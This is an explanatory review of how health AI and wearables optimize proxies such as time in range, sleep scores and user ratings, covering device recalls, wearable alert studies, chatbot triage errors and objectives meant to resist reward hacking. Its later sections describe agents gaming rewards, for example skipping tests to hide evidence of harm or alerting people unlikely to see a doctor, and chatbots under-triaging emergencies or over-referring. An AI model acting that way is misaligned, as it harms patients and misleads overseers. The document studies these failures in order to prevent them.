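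A false high becomes dangerous faster than a false low. In September 2024, the FDA announced a smaller recall of Libre 3 sensors that could read too high, with two reported injuries, according to the American College of Physicians (ACP, 2024). A closed loop acting on such a reading would deliver insulin the person didn't need, and the reading might hide the resulting low glucose.

Software can fail even when the sensor is accurate. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) describes a version of Control-IQ+ that miscalculated the glucose trend across gaps in the data when readings were above 255 mg/dL, so it could give too much or too little insulin. Tandem had distributed only 85 of the Mobi pumps covered by that notice. A second defect, in October 2025, affected 122,958 units. According to PlainRecalls, a site that republishes FDA records,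 pumps paired with one type of sensor could give an unexpected correction dose.

A safety feature caused the largest number of reported injuries. Insulin pumps stop and sound an alarm when they detect a blocked tube. Some Tandem Mobi pumps did this when nothing was blocked, and insulin stayed off until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), a summary of the agency's notice, reports 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths as of October 28, 2026. A person with type 1 diabetes can safely go without insulin delivery for an hour or two, but a user who sleeps through the alarm can wake up seriously ill. Designers often treat switching off as the safe response to doubt, but Control-IQ's return to a preset flow when the sensor drops out is a better default because the patient still gets ordinary treatment.

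### Twin Health's program for type 2 diabetes

Twin Health, a US company, sells a program that uses a glucose sensor and other devices to advise people with type 2 diabetes on food, activity and sleep. Its software predicts how a person's glucose and weight will respond to changes, and the company's clinicians make the medical decisions. *Doctor visits leave blind spots. AI is filling them in* (Mills, 2026) describes a randomized trial of the program that the Cleveland Clinic led.

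The trial enrolled 150 overweight adults with type 2 diabetes, 100 in the program and 50 in usual care. According to HealthDay's *AI enabled bundle of sensors coaching aids type 2 diabetes outcomes*, the primary endpoint was an HbA1c below 6.5% at 12 months without any glucose-lowering drug except metformin. In the program, 71% achieved this, compared with 2.4% in usual care. Participants lost 8.6% of their weight in the program and 4.6% in usual care.

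The results are impressive for a lifestyle program, but the gap between 71% and 2.4% overstates the difference in health. Stopping drugs was an aim of the program and part of the endpoint. In usual care, a doctor would normally leave the prescription alone if a patient reached an HbA1c of 6.3% on two drugs, but the trial would count that patient as a failure. The 2.4% is also probably one person. One in 50 would be 2%, so the figure suggests that the analysis left out some participants or estimated their results. Mills points out that the trial tested the whole package, so it can't show how much the AI contributed.

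Both parts of the primary endpoint are proxies. Fewer prescriptions save patients money and help them avoid side effects. But some newer diabetes drugs protect the heart or kidneys in ways that HbA1c doesn't capture. Twin Health's *New Peer-Reviewed Study in New England Journal of Medicine Catalyst* (2025) presents lower use of GLP-1 drugs as a benefit. For a patient with heart disease, stopping such a drug could raise the risk of a heart attack while the endpoint improved.

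A one-year trial of 150 people was too small and too short to measure effects on heart attacks, kidney failure or deaths. Twin Health makes wider claims on its website, including that 66% of patients "normalized hypertension" and that the program improves quality of life. Blood pressure is another marker. Quality of life is a patient outcome, but participants knew whether they were getting the program, which could have biased the result. *Digital twin in managing hypertension among people with type 2* reports on an earlier trial in India with 319 participants, which also measured markers, in this case blood pressure and protein in the urine.

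The best evidence on whether such changes last long enough to matter comes from Look AHEAD, a US trial of intensive diet and exercise coaching in 5,145 overweight people with type 2 diabetes. After a year, the coached group had also lost 8.6% of its weight, and its HbA1c had improved. But the researchers stopped the trial after a median of 9.6 years because coaching had not reduced heart attacks, strokes or cardiovascular deaths. The coached group did have better mobility and less kidney disease, among other benefits. Twin Health's program might do better if its sensors help people keep the weight off, but a one-year result can't show whether they do.

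### Glucose sensors for people without diabetes

In 2024, Dexcom and Abbott started selling glucose sensors in the United States without a prescription, including to people who don't have diabetes. Many buyers want to "flatten their curve" by reducing the rise in glucose after meals.

Healthy people's glucose leaves the textbook range of 70 to 140 mg/dL every day. In 2019, Viral Shah and colleagues put sensors on 153 people without diabetes. A typical participant spent 96% of the time in that range, about 30 minutes a day above it and 15 minutes below it. Nicole Spartano and colleagues later found that people in an older group whose laboratory tests were normal spent about three hours a day above 140. An agent that sent an alert at 140 would therefore alert nearly everyone, and older wearers would probably get more alerts.

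Wearing a sensor may change what people eat. *Behavioral and Psychosocial Effects of Participant-Visible Continuous Glucose Monitoring* reviewed 12 studies in adults without diabetes. In an eight-week randomized trial, people given a sensor and advice on low-glycemic food ate about 15 grams less carbohydrate than people given only the advice. The sensor had no clear effect on physical activity, and the evidence was too limited to show a psychological benefit or rule out harm. For people at high risk of diabetes, *Continuous Glucose Monitoring in People at High Risk of Diabetes and Dysglycaemia* (Liarakos, Panagiotou and colleagues, 2025) found promising results in some groups but no strong evidence for general use.

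No trial has shown that using a sensor to flatten the glucose curve prevents heart disease or death in people without diabetes. The closest test, the 2017 ACE trial, used acarbose, a drug that slows the digestion of starch and so reduces the rise in glucose after meals. Researchers gave acarbose or a placebo to 6,522 Chinese patients who had heart disease and raised glucose but not diabetes. After five years, 18% fewer people on acarbose had developed diabetes, but they had about as many cardiovascular events as the placebo group. People with normal glucose have less to gain from reducing the rise after meals than these patients did.

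Flattening the glucose curve can also worsen other aspects of health. A person who replaces oatmeal with bacon will have a flatter curve after breakfast but probably higher LDL cholesterol over time. A coach with access only to the glucose sensor would recommend the change because its data don't include cholesterol.

### Why the proxy works better in type 1 diabetes

Glucose is a good target in type 1 diabetes largely because treatment replaces the insulin that the disease removed. High glucose damages the eyes and kidneys, and a randomized trial showed that lowering it with insulin reduces that damage. The controller uses the same drug as that trial. Doctors in ACCORD, by contrast, combined several drugs to reach their target, and any of them could have affected survival in ways other than by lowering glucose.

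The glucose sensor that measures insulin's benefit also detects its most dangerous side effect, hypoglycemia, usually within an hour or two. Developers can therefore include both in the objective and test within weeks whether the balance is right. Because doctors know roughly how much insulin is dangerous, developers can also set firm dose limits that don't depend on accurate predictions.

Ketoacidosis is the main fast harm that a glucose sensor doesn't measure directly. A lack of insulin causes acids to build up in the blood and usually raises glucose too, but the sensor measures only the glucose.

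Closed loops improve the proxy, time in range, more in type 2 diabetes than in type 1, but the evidence that patients benefit is weaker. Ali, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, pooled 10 trials with 786 participants and found that closed loops raised time in range by 22 percentage points, nearly twice the gain that Fan and colleagues found in type 1. People with type 2 diabetes often die of heart disease, which also depends on blood pressure, cholesterol and weight, and extra insulin tends to add weight. A controller that manages only glucose could control it very well and leave most of the risk of heart disease unchanged.

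## Consumer wearables and language-model agents in use

A closed-loop pump acts on a reading within minutes, but an alert on a watch has no effect until the wearer responds. They may ignore it, worry about it, ask a chatbot or see a doctor. Whether a consumer device helps or harms therefore depends on the wearer's response as well as on the sensor.

### The Apple Heart Study

In 2019, Marco Perez and colleagues reported on 419,297 Americans who owned an Apple Watch and had no known atrial fibrillation. The watch checked the wearer's pulse at intervals and sent a notification if five of six checks were irregular. Over about four months, 2,161 people (0.5%) received a notification. The share was 0.16% among people under 40 and about 3% among those 65 or older.

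The researchers mailed ECG patches to people who had received a notification. Only 450 returned a patch with usable data, and 34% of these showed AF. That figure probably understates how often the watch was right, because people put on the patch an average of 13 days after the notification and AF comes and goes. When the watch sent another notification while someone was wearing the patch, the ECG showed AF at that moment 84% of the time. But these people had already had one notification, so they were more likely than other watch wearers to have AF. In the Fitbit Heart Study, about 1% of the 455,699 participants received a notification, and patches confirmed AF in 32% of those who returned a usable one.

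A wearer can take an ECG on the watch after a notification. *Intelligent Real-Time Healthcare and Biomedical Monitoring Systems* cites a meta-analysis of 11 studies in which the Apple Watch ECG had a sensitivity of 94.8% and a specificity of 95%. If 1% of users have AF when they record the ECG, 16% of positive results will be correct. If 34% have it, as among those who returned a patch, 91% will be correct, provided the two methods make independent errors. Suggesting an ECG after a notification is therefore a good use of the test, but if an agent suggests one to everybody every morning, most of the positive results will be false.

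In a survey 90 days after the notification, 57% of respondents had contacted a doctor outside the study. Doctors often recommended more tests or a specialist, and some prescribed a new medicine. Everyone had a watch, so the study can't show how many of these visits and prescriptions would have happened anyway. At the end of the study, 404 people who had received a notification (43%) reported a new AF diagnosis, as did 3,070 people who had not (1%). Most new diagnoses came about without a notification because the second group was about 300 times larger.

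According to the European Society of Cardiology's congress program (ESC, 2026), a Stanford researcher presented an analysis in August 2026 of anticoagulant prescriptions after notifications in the study. Prescription counts are useful, but the prescription rate alone would not show whether wearers benefited, because the balance of strokes and bleeds depends on each person's stroke risk and amount of AF.

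### Worry, appointments and procedures

Doctors who see people after an alert often find nothing to treat. In 2020, Kirk Wyatt and colleagues reviewed 264 Mayo Clinic patients whose records mentioned an Apple Watch and an abnormal pulse. Only 30 (11%) received a heart diagnosis that called for action. The review had no comparison group, and it missed everyone who ignored an alert or sought care elsewhere.

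Studies have found that people with atrial fibrillation (AF) who use wearables worry more and receive more care than those who don't. Lindsey Rosman and colleagues (2024) surveyed 172 patients with AF, 83 of whom used a wearable. The wearable users were more preoccupied with their symptoms and used more AF-related care, and about one in five felt anxious when the device reported an irregular rhythm. In 2021, Libo Wang and colleagues matched 125 AF patients who had wearables with 500 who did not. Average pulse rates were about the same, but 17.6% of the patients with wearables had an ablation, a procedure that destroys the heart tissue causing the abnormal rhythm, compared with 7.4% of the others.

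Neither study shows that the devices were responsible. Patients who are anxious or want the most active treatment may be more likely to buy a watch. Ablation can relieve symptoms that a pulse rate doesn't reflect, so the extra procedures were not necessarily wasted.

LOOP, the Danish trial of implanted recorders, assigned monitoring at random and found no sign that monitoring made people without a diagnosis feel worse. But its participants had no screen to check. A watch can show its wearer a new number every few minutes, so the result may not apply to watches.

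In a 2023 randomized experiment, Octavia Zahrt and colleagues gave 162 adults an Apple Watch and secretly altered the step counts that some of them saw. People who saw counts that were too low ate less healthily, felt worse and had higher blood pressure than people who saw accurate ones. The results suggest that seeing an inaccurate metric from a health agent can harm users, even if nobody makes a medical decision based on it.

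Randomized trials of wearables are rare. A 2025 scoping review in *PLOS Digital Health* covered 80 studies of wearables, and only 8%, or about six, were randomized trials.

### Orthosomnia

In 2017, Kelly Baron and colleagues coined the term orthosomnia for an unhealthy preoccupation with perfecting one's sleep data. They described three patients who came to a sleep clinic because of what their trackers showed. Some trusted the tracker over a laboratory sleep study, and some spent longer in bed to raise the hours it recorded, which can make insomnia worse. These patients were optimizing a proxy for good sleep themselves, without an AI agent. Three case reports can't show how common the problem is or whether the trackers caused it, since all three patients could have slept badly anyway.

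Randomized studies show that feedback on sleep can do harm or good. In 2018, Dimitri Gavriloff and colleagues gave 63 people with insomnia a wrist device and false feedback. Those told they had slept badly felt less alert and were in a worse mood during the day than those told they had slept well. But in a 2023 trial by Marie-Antoinette Spina and colleagues, 113 people with insomnia received either feedback from sleep wearables, with guidance on interpreting it, or ordinary sleep education. Insomnia improved more in the feedback group.

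The guidance probably mattered, and a language model could provide something like it cheaply. But a model that aimed for a higher sleep score would be a poor guide. One of the best-supported treatments for insomnia starts by cutting the time a person spends in bed so that they sleep more soundly, and total sleep often falls for the first week or two. An agent that judged the treatment by the weekly score might well advise the user to stop just before it started to work.

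### How Google's Personal Health Agent works

The Personal Health Agent, Google's research prototype, is among the most extensively tested agents that discuss wearable data. Xu and Heydari published their full evaluation in *Nature* on October 21, 2026. They had started by sorting 1,370 questions from searches, chats and a Fitbit forum into four kinds: general health knowledge, the user's own data, wellness advice and symptoms. Since these call for different skills, the prototype divides the work among three sub-agents, each a language model with its own instructions and tools:

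- The data science agent turns a question into a written plan for statistical analysis, then writes and runs code to carry it out. If the code fails, it uses the error message to try again.
- The domain expert agent searches medical sources and interprets the user's sensor data and blood tests.
- The health coach agent asks about goals, obstacles and earlier attempts before it recommends anything.

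A fourth component, the orchestrator, puts one sub-agent in charge of each question and chooses others to support it. If a user asks how to sleep better based on last week's data, the coach leads and the data science agent analyzes the data. The lead agent then checks the draft answer for gaps, and the orchestrator saves the user's goals and the main findings for later conversations.

Xu and Heydari tested the parts separately and then together. In the first four rows of the table, the baseline is the underlying Gemini model without the added structure. In the last two, the baselines are a system in which the three sub-agents worked in parallel and a single-agent system.

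| Test | Judged by | Prototype | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of analysis plans | Language model checked against experts | 75.6% | 53.7% |
| Code that passed on the first attempt | Automatic tests | 75.5% | 58.4% |
| Medical and fitness exam questions | Answer keys | 83.6% | 81.8% |
| Health summaries rated useful | 5 doctors | 65% | 30% |
| Ranked best overall in live conversations | 45 users | 46.7% | 28.9% and 24.4% |
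| Ranked best overall in the same conversations | 3 health coaches | 66.7% | 20.7% and 12.6% |

The data science agent's structure helped most with missing data. The agent earned 66.5% of the available points for checking whether there was enough data to answer the question, compared with 5.3% for the base model. This check matters a lot with wearables, because a month with 12 usable nights can produce a convincing but meaningless trend. Even after up to five repair attempts, the agent's code failed about one test in five, and few users could spot the error in the answer.

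The analysis scores are also a weak measure of whether the agent chose a good proxy. In the 2025 preprint, Xu and Heydari scored each plan out of 18 points, with only one point for how well the whole plan matched what the user wanted to know. A plan that handled the wrong metric correctly could lose that point and still score 94%.

The coaches noticed much larger differences between the systems than the users did. Xu and Heydari attribute this to flaws that matter for safe and effective guidance but that users don't readily see. A company that tuned its agent on users' ratings alone might therefore miss these flaws. The coaches' expertise also had gaps, since two specialized in fitness and one in sleep. Doctors judged only the written summaries.

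### The harm ratings behind the 17% figure

Five doctors reviewed summaries that Google's prototype health agent wrote of 30 people's questionnaires, wearable data and blood tests. Xu and Heydari report that 83% of the summaries had no or minimal potential for harm, 15% had potential for mild harm and 2% for moderate to severe harm. Diaz (2026), in *Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps*, cited the same test and reported safety gaps in 17% of the summaries.

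In the preprint, each doctor rated the harm that could result if the user believed the summary and acted on it. Mild harm was temporary and might need medical care but not a hospital stay. Moderate harm was serious but reversible, and severe harm meant permanent injury or death. The doctors rated the likelihood of harm separately, so the 17% may include harms they considered very unlikely and doesn't mean that one user in six would be hurt.

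The percentages are probably shares of ratings, although Diaz describes them as shares of summaries. One summary out of 30 would be 3.3%, so 2% can't be a whole number of summaries. If five doctors each rated all 30 summaries, there would be 150 ratings, of which 17% is about 25 and 2% is three. Those three ratings could be for three different summaries or for one that worried three doctors, and the implications for safety would be quite different.

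The harm scale also combines opposite errors. A summary that overlooks failing kidneys and one that leads to an unnecessary scan for a healthy person can receive the same rating, though a developer would need to fix them differently. Overdiagnosis would be especially hard to detect. The doctors checked whether values were accurate, whether suggested actions were justified and whether the summary highlighted the most important findings, but they were not directly asked whether a real abnormality was too minor to mention.

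Another question gave credit for connecting different kinds of data, and the prototype did well on it (79.4% against 50.0%). But a plausible connection isn't always informative. In a sample conversation in the preprint, the agent tells a user that their deep sleep of 12.7% is below the recommended range and probably related to their low readiness score. Manufacturers commonly use sleep data to calculate readiness, so the two numbers could fall together even if the user felt fine.

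In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026), clinicians graded a version of a health agent that also received predictions from SensorFM, a model of wearable data. They considered harm, relevance and how well the agent justified its answers. The agent was told to base its answers on the data provided, including the predictions, so it could follow its instructions and still mislead the user if a prediction was wrong.

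*From Days to Minutes* (2026) tested Sentinel, an agent that sorts readings from home blood pressure cuffs, oximeters and scales by urgency. The test used past data from patients with chronic diseases, and no care decisions depended on the results. The agent and clinicians classified readings under the same guidelines. Agreement with clinicians is a sensible first test, but an agent that learned to match overcautious clinicians would also be overcautious.

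### Missed emergencies and unneeded referrals

Many people already use chatbots to decide whether they need care. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used one for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which can connect to a user's Apple Health data, in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 variations, for a total of 960 responses. It handled classic emergencies such as stroke correctly. But in 52% of emergencies overall, it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed, such as seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours for diabetic ketoacidosis. According to *CARE-Bench*, it also recommended too much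 care in 64.8% of the cases that people could have managed at home.

Recognizing emergencies correctly would not stop even a cautious agent from making unneeded referrals, because most people who consult it are not in danger. Suppose that, of 1,000 people who consult an agent with these error rates, 10 have an emergency and 700 could stay at home. The agent would underestimate about 5 of the emergencies and send about 454 people for care they don't need. The actual numbers would differ because the researchers chose the cases to be informative rather than drawing them from real conversations.

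In borderline cases, the odds that the system would give a different recommendation were almost 12 times as high when the case mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms. Most of the changes were toward less urgent care. A reassuring score from a watch might have a similar effect, but the study did not test that.

The format of the test accounts for some of these errors. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested six leading models on the benchmark, focusing on the four emergency cases behind the benchmark's headline result. In the original format, the models' advice was not urgent enough 17% of the time. When the researchers rewrote the cases in more natural language, the rate was 21% if the models had to choose a letter and 50% if they could answer freely. In every free answer that counted as a miss, the model recommended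 same-day care, and most were conditional plans that invited the patient to reply. Same-day care may still be too slow for someone who can't breathe, but it is much safer than waiting two days.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that newer chatbots did better in a test of respiratory questions. Each model gave 150 responses, 50 of them to high-risk cases.

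| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice not urgent enough, all cases | 4.7% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Advice not urgent enough, high-risk cases | 8% | 16% | 22% |
| Advice too urgent, all cases | 5.3% | 6.7% | 7.3% |

ChatGPT-5.5 had the lowest rates of recommending too little care and of recommending too much, so a better model can reduce missed emergencies without sending more people to the doctor. These rates aren't directly comparable with those for ChatGPT Health because the questions and scoring differed.

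These tests all start from a written description of a problem. Many conversations with a wearable's agent will instead start from an alert sent to someone who feels well. Dangerous conditions will be rarer among these people, and unnecessary referrals will probably make up a larger share of the harm.

### Health Guardian and blood pressure alerts

Health Guardian is a group of health and safety features in the Google Health app. *Our new health and safety tools are live in the Google Health app* (Weaver, 2026) announced on September 24 that Pixel Watch users could start using them. A month later, Google extended Health Guardian to the Fitbit Air tracker, according to *Google Health 5.11 rolling out with Fitbit Air Health Guardian* (Li, 2026).

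One of the features, Blood Pressure Trends, produces a monthly report that may warn the wearer of high blood pressure. *I like Google Health's biggest features of 2026* (Boxall, 2026) points out that Google describes the feature as backed by clinical research but states in the small print that it is for "general wellness and informational purposes only". Google also says the product is not intended to diagnose any disease.

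On November 5, 2026, Google Research's *Detecting signs of hypertension using wearable sensors* presented a system that detects signs of high blood pressure using a smartwatch's light and motion sensors, with details in a *Nature* paper. Results for a research model apply to a product only if the product uses the same model, amount of data and alert threshold. To judge Blood Pressure Trends, a doctor would need to know how many people with high blood pressure its reports miss and how many people without it receive false warnings.

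The FDA cleared Apple's hypertension notifications in 2025. Apple reported that, in a validation study of about 2,200 people, the feature detected 41% of those with high blood pressure and wrongly alerted about 8% of the rest. At these rates, if 150 of 1,000 younger wearers had high blood pressure, the feature would correctly alert about 62 people, wrongly alert 68 and miss 88. If 450 of the 1,000 had high blood pressure, as might be true of an older group, about 81% of alerts would be correct, but 265 people with the condition would get no alert.

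High blood pressure is a relatively good target for such a feature. Wearers can check an alert with a home cuff within days, and trials have shown that treatment prevents strokes. False reassurance is probably the greater danger, since a wearer who never gets an alert may stop measuring with a cuff.

Alerts may also fail to help because doctors don't trust them. Boxall got checked because of wearable data, and the tests found nothing wrong. Boxall showed the data to doctors, nurses and paramedics at several appointments over a month, and all of them dismissed it as unreliable. This is one person's experience. Boxall also cites a British poll of 2,000 adults in which 60% had at some point looked at their wearable's data and not understood it.

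### Good answers and better health

Developers mostly judge language-model agents by asking people to rate their answers. Google Research's *How we are building the personal health coach* describes an evaluation of safety, helpfulness, accuracy, relevance and personalization with more than a million human annotations. That many ratings make the average precise, but they don't remove errors the raters share. If raters prefer answers that include something to improve, an agent can score higher by reporting problems in healthy people.

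A good answer also helps only if the user understands it and acts on it. Andrew Bean and colleagues tested this in a randomized study of 1,298 people in Britain, who read medical scenarios and decided what might be wrong and where to seek care. On their own, the language models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 35%, and they chose the right level of care no more often than a control group that used its usual methods, such as searching the web. Users often left out important details or didn't follow the advice. The models dated from 2024 and current ones are better, but the experiment shows that a model's accuracy on its own can greatly overstate how much it helps users.

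Xu and Heydari acknowledge that they measured conversation quality and short-term performance, not lasting changes in behavior or health. Their 45 users role-played someone with a similar health profile, so no one experienced the consequences of the advice. They call for longer studies of people using the agent for themselves, and for tests of both false reassurance and unnecessary escalation.

Longer studies can show that a device that seemed to help does not. In a trial published in 2016, John Jakicic and colleagues enrolled 471 young adults in a weight-loss program and gave half of them a wearable that tracked activity. After two years, the people with the wearable had lost 3.5 kg, while the others had lost 5.9 kg. Nobody knows exactly why, though some wearers may have relied on the device and paid less attention to what they ate.

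Matthew Jörke and colleagues ran one of the few randomized studies of a language-model coach that measured users' behavior. For four weeks, 54 people used an activity app called Bloom, either with the coach or without it. Both groups became more active, with no significant difference between them, but the coach improved users' attitudes toward exercise. If the researchers had asked only about attitudes, they might have concluded that the coach was making people healthier.

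## Objectives that account for outcomes, harms and uncertainty

Time in range, sleep scores and user ratings can all mislead, but a developer still has to give the agent something to optimize. Researchers have proposed several objectives that should be harder to exploit. Most of the experiments use simulators, where the researchers know the true objective and can check the agent against it.

### When an alert is worth sending

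One improvement is to charge the agent for the harm its alerts do. Suppose a reading suggests that a wearer has a disease, and the probability that she has it is p. Of the people who have it, a share d are overdiagnosed. Finding the disease in one of the others brings a benefit B, while finding it in an overdiagnosed person leads only to needless treatment, with harm T. A false alarm does harm H, and every alert costs c in follow-up tests and time. With everything in the same units, an alert is worth sending if

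p[(1 − d)B − dT] − (1 − p)H − c > 0

The square bracket is the average value of a correct alert. Solving for p gives the alert threshold:

p > (H + c) / [(1 − d)B − dT + H]

The table uses illustrative values of B = 100, T = 20, H = 5 and c = 1.

| Share overdiagnosed (d) | Average value of a correct alert, before follow-up costs | Lowest p that justifies an alert |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 6% |
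| 0.5 | 40 | 13% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 67% |
| 0.83 or more | Less than 1 | None |

A developer who scores an agent only on detections in effect sets d, H, T and c to zero. The condition then becomes pB > 0, which any reading satisfies unless it rules out the disease. In the last row, even a perfect detector should not send an alert.

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a similar threshold for doctors in 1980, without the separate term for overdiagnosis. The inputs are hard to find. The threshold rises from 29% to 67% as d increases from 0.7 to 0.8, and few studies estimate overdiagnosis that precisely. With the values above, the 34% chance of AF after a notification in the Apple Heart Study would justify an alert if half of the cases were overdiagnosed, but not if 80% were. The value of d also depends on the person and the abnormality, and should differ between a ten-minute episode of AF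 and one that lasts two days.

The formula compares alerting only with staying silent, but the agent can also take a second reading. Suppose p is 10% and d is 0.5. Alerting 100 such people would do a net harm of 150 units. If the agent instead waits for a second reading that confirms 90% of true cases and rules out 80% of false alarms, it alerts 27 people, 9 of whom have the disease, for a net benefit of 243 units. Waiting makes sense if the disease progresses slowly, but not if it could kill the person overnight.

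Penalizing an agent for harm can also teach it to avoid evidence of that harm. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, warn that a hospital agent that decides which tests to order might skip blood tests to avoid evidence of a worsening infection. Similarly, if a wearable's agent lost points only for false alarms that a doctor had recorded, it could raise its score by alerting people who rarely see a doctor. To prevent this, the developer could fully follow up a random sample of alerts and base the agent's penalty on the false-alarm rate in that sample.

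### Limits on harms that people can name

An objective that penalizes harm must set the size of the penalty, and that size may be wrong. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) describes an insulin controller that loses 15,000 points when its predicted glucose falls to 39 mg/dL or below. Even with this penalty, an agent that maximizes its expected score would accept a 1-in-15,000 chance of such a low for one extra point.

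The alternative is to limit the harm separately. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, require a learning algorithm to satisfy

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the data, a is the algorithm and a(D) is the policy it produces. The function g measures how much more of the unwanted outcome this policy causes than the current one. If δ is 0.05, the algorithm can have at most a 5% chance of producing a policy that makes the outcome more common. The user only has to recognize the unwanted outcome when it occurs. The algorithm uses statistical tests on past data to check whether a new policy is safe enough, and keeps the current policy if it cannot find a safe enough one.

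Thomas and colleagues tested a constrained algorithm on a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, using policies that set the insulin dose before each meal. Over 200 trials, a standard algorithm often chose policies that made low glucose more common, even though its reward penalized low glucose. The constrained algorithm never did, and it could improve the treatment with three to six months of data. Zero failures in 200 trials is still compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 1.5%.

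This guarantee covers one update of the policy. An agent that updated every month with δ at 0.05 could have up to a 46% chance of at least one harmful update in a year, assuming independent errors. To keep the yearly chance within 5%, the developer would have to lower δ to about 0.004 for each update. The guarantee is also relative to current treatment, so a patient who already has frequent lows may continue to have them.

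A safety limit that holds for the patients in the training data may not hold for others. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained agents with eight algorithms that maximize a reward while keeping an average penalty below a set level. The agents did well on the simulated patients they had trained on but frequently violated safety limits on new ones, whose bodies absorbed and responded to insulin differently. The problem appeared across three types of diabetes treatment and three age groups.

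Kwon and colleagues reduced these violations with a shield, a separate program that checks each recommendation before it reaches the patient. The shield combines the agent's most likely insulin doses with possible meals and predicts how glucose would respond to each combination. It then makes the agent much less likely to choose any that would take glucose out of range. If glucose is below 60 mg/dL, the shield blocks insulin and recommends carbohydrate whatever the prediction. For two of the stronger algorithms, the shield raised time in range by 13% to 14%.

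Kwon and colleagues switched off the shield's predictions when glucose was between 60 and 80 mg/dL because small prediction errors in that range made it recommend carbohydrate repeatedly, so even a safety check can cause overtreatment. A shield also works only for harms it can predict within hours.

### Whether constraints only move the problem

Constraints may only move the specification problem elsewhere, because a designer who forgot to include a harm in the reward will probably forget it in the constraints too. Singha (2026) argues in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit a flawed reward. In one of the paper's tests, agents crossed a grid containing traps that offered a tempting reward but were bad under the true objective. A constrained algorithm entered the traps about 4,300 times, as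 often as an ordinary one. Thomas and colleagues also say that their method does not prevent harms the user never considered.

But their own experiment is evidence against the strong version of the objection. Both algorithms had information about low glucose. The standard one penalized lows and often made them more common, while the other set a limit on them and did not. How a designer specifies a known harm therefore matters, even if the designer's knowledge stays the same. A limit is also easier to specify than the size of a penalty. Few patients could say how many hours at 200 mg/dL are as bad as one hour at 60, but most could say that they don't want more lows than they have now.

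A designer can also guard against unforeseen harms by setting a limit on a broad outcome, such as deaths or hospital admissions from any cause. Monitoring against such a limit could have revealed the harm from the drugs in CAST, even if no one understood how they killed patients. However, a trial would need about 800 deaths and more than 60,000 patient-years to reliably detect a 22% rise in deaths, like the one in ACCORD, among patients at similar risk. A company with a million such users would accumulate that much data in under a month, but it would also need a randomized comparison group and reliable records of who had died.

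The objection is therefore mostly right about harms that nobody measures, and much weaker for harms that somebody does.

### Optimizing against the worst plausible reward

Occupancy regularization, tested in the insulin simulator, keeps an agent close to the base policy but still treats the proxy as the correct reward. Liu and colleagues instead assume that the proxy is one of many rewards that could be correct. Their max-min method considers every possible true reward that has a given correlation r with the proxy under the base policy. For each policy the agent tries, the method finds the reward on which that policy scores lowest, then adjusts the policy to score higher on that reward.

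The worst reward tends to be low in situations that the new policy leads to much more often than the base policy does. For example, if an agent has started keeping patients' glucose at 250 mg/dL because it is cheap, the method will give that level a low reward unless the correlation rules this out.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on the insulin task in which cost is the proxy and health risk determines the true reward. Higher numbers are better in every column, and worst-case scores are scaled so that the base policy scores 0.

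| Training | True reward (thousands) | Proxy reward | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −79.7 | −117.8 | 0 |
| Occupancy regularization | −49.7 | −67.5 | −27.5 |
| The same, with a better estimate of the distance from the base policy | −48.3 | −59.6 | −8.8 |
| Max-min | −48.2 | −66.4 | −1.7 |

Max-min reduced the patient's health risk by about 40% compared with the base policy, but the better version of occupancy regularization did just as well. Max-min's advantage was in the worst case, but even there it scored below zero, so the calculation could not guarantee that patients would be better off than with the base policy, although in fact they were. Much of the improvement in the worst case came from measuring more accurately how far the agent had moved from the base policy.

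These results assume a correlation of 0.9. If the true correlation were lower, the same policy's worst case would be worse. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the correlation to assume. In two other tasks, assuming a moderate value of 0.3 to 0.4 led to policies that were more robust across a range of true correlations.

The method also needs to detect situations that never occur under the base policy, because the correlation gives no protection there. The network meant to detect them found none in the insulin task, but Liu and colleagues warn that it may have missed rare ones. A developer should therefore not treat a lack of detections as proof that no such situations occurred.

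In another version of the method, the designer lists the factors that might matter and an algorithm searches for the worst weights. This could suit health agents, since doctors can list strokes, bleeds and costs more easily than they can weigh them. But the list has to be complete. In a simulation of pandemic policy, this version's worst-case score was 0.65 when the test included only the factors in the proxy, and fell to −0.17 when Liu and colleagues added the political cost of lockdowns, which the proxy had left out.

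### Correcting a proxy from feedback

Another approach is to keep the proxy and correct its mistakes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues developed a method called preference-based reward repair, which works in rounds:

1. Train an agent on the current reward.
2. Show a person pairs of runs, one from this agent and one from the base policy, and ask which is better.
3. Learn a correction that makes the reward agree with the answers, add it to the original proxy and train again.

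Many corrections to the proxy would fit the same answers, so the method favors small ones. It mostly leaves the proxy unchanged where the proxy already ranks a pair of runs correctly. Where the ranking is wrong, the method lowers the reward for the worse run instead of raising the reward for the better one, because harmful proxies usually reward bad behavior too much.

In the insulin task, the repaired reward led to better health than any alternative tested, including a reward learned entirely from preferences. This is impressive because the proxy also had the opposite flaw, giving too little credit to good treatment that cost more. However, when training on the repaired reward continued for longer than it had during the repair, the patient's health eventually got worse. The repair had corrected the mistakes agents had made so far, and further optimization probably led to new ones. Developers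 should therefore keep collecting comparisons as long as the agent keeps learning.

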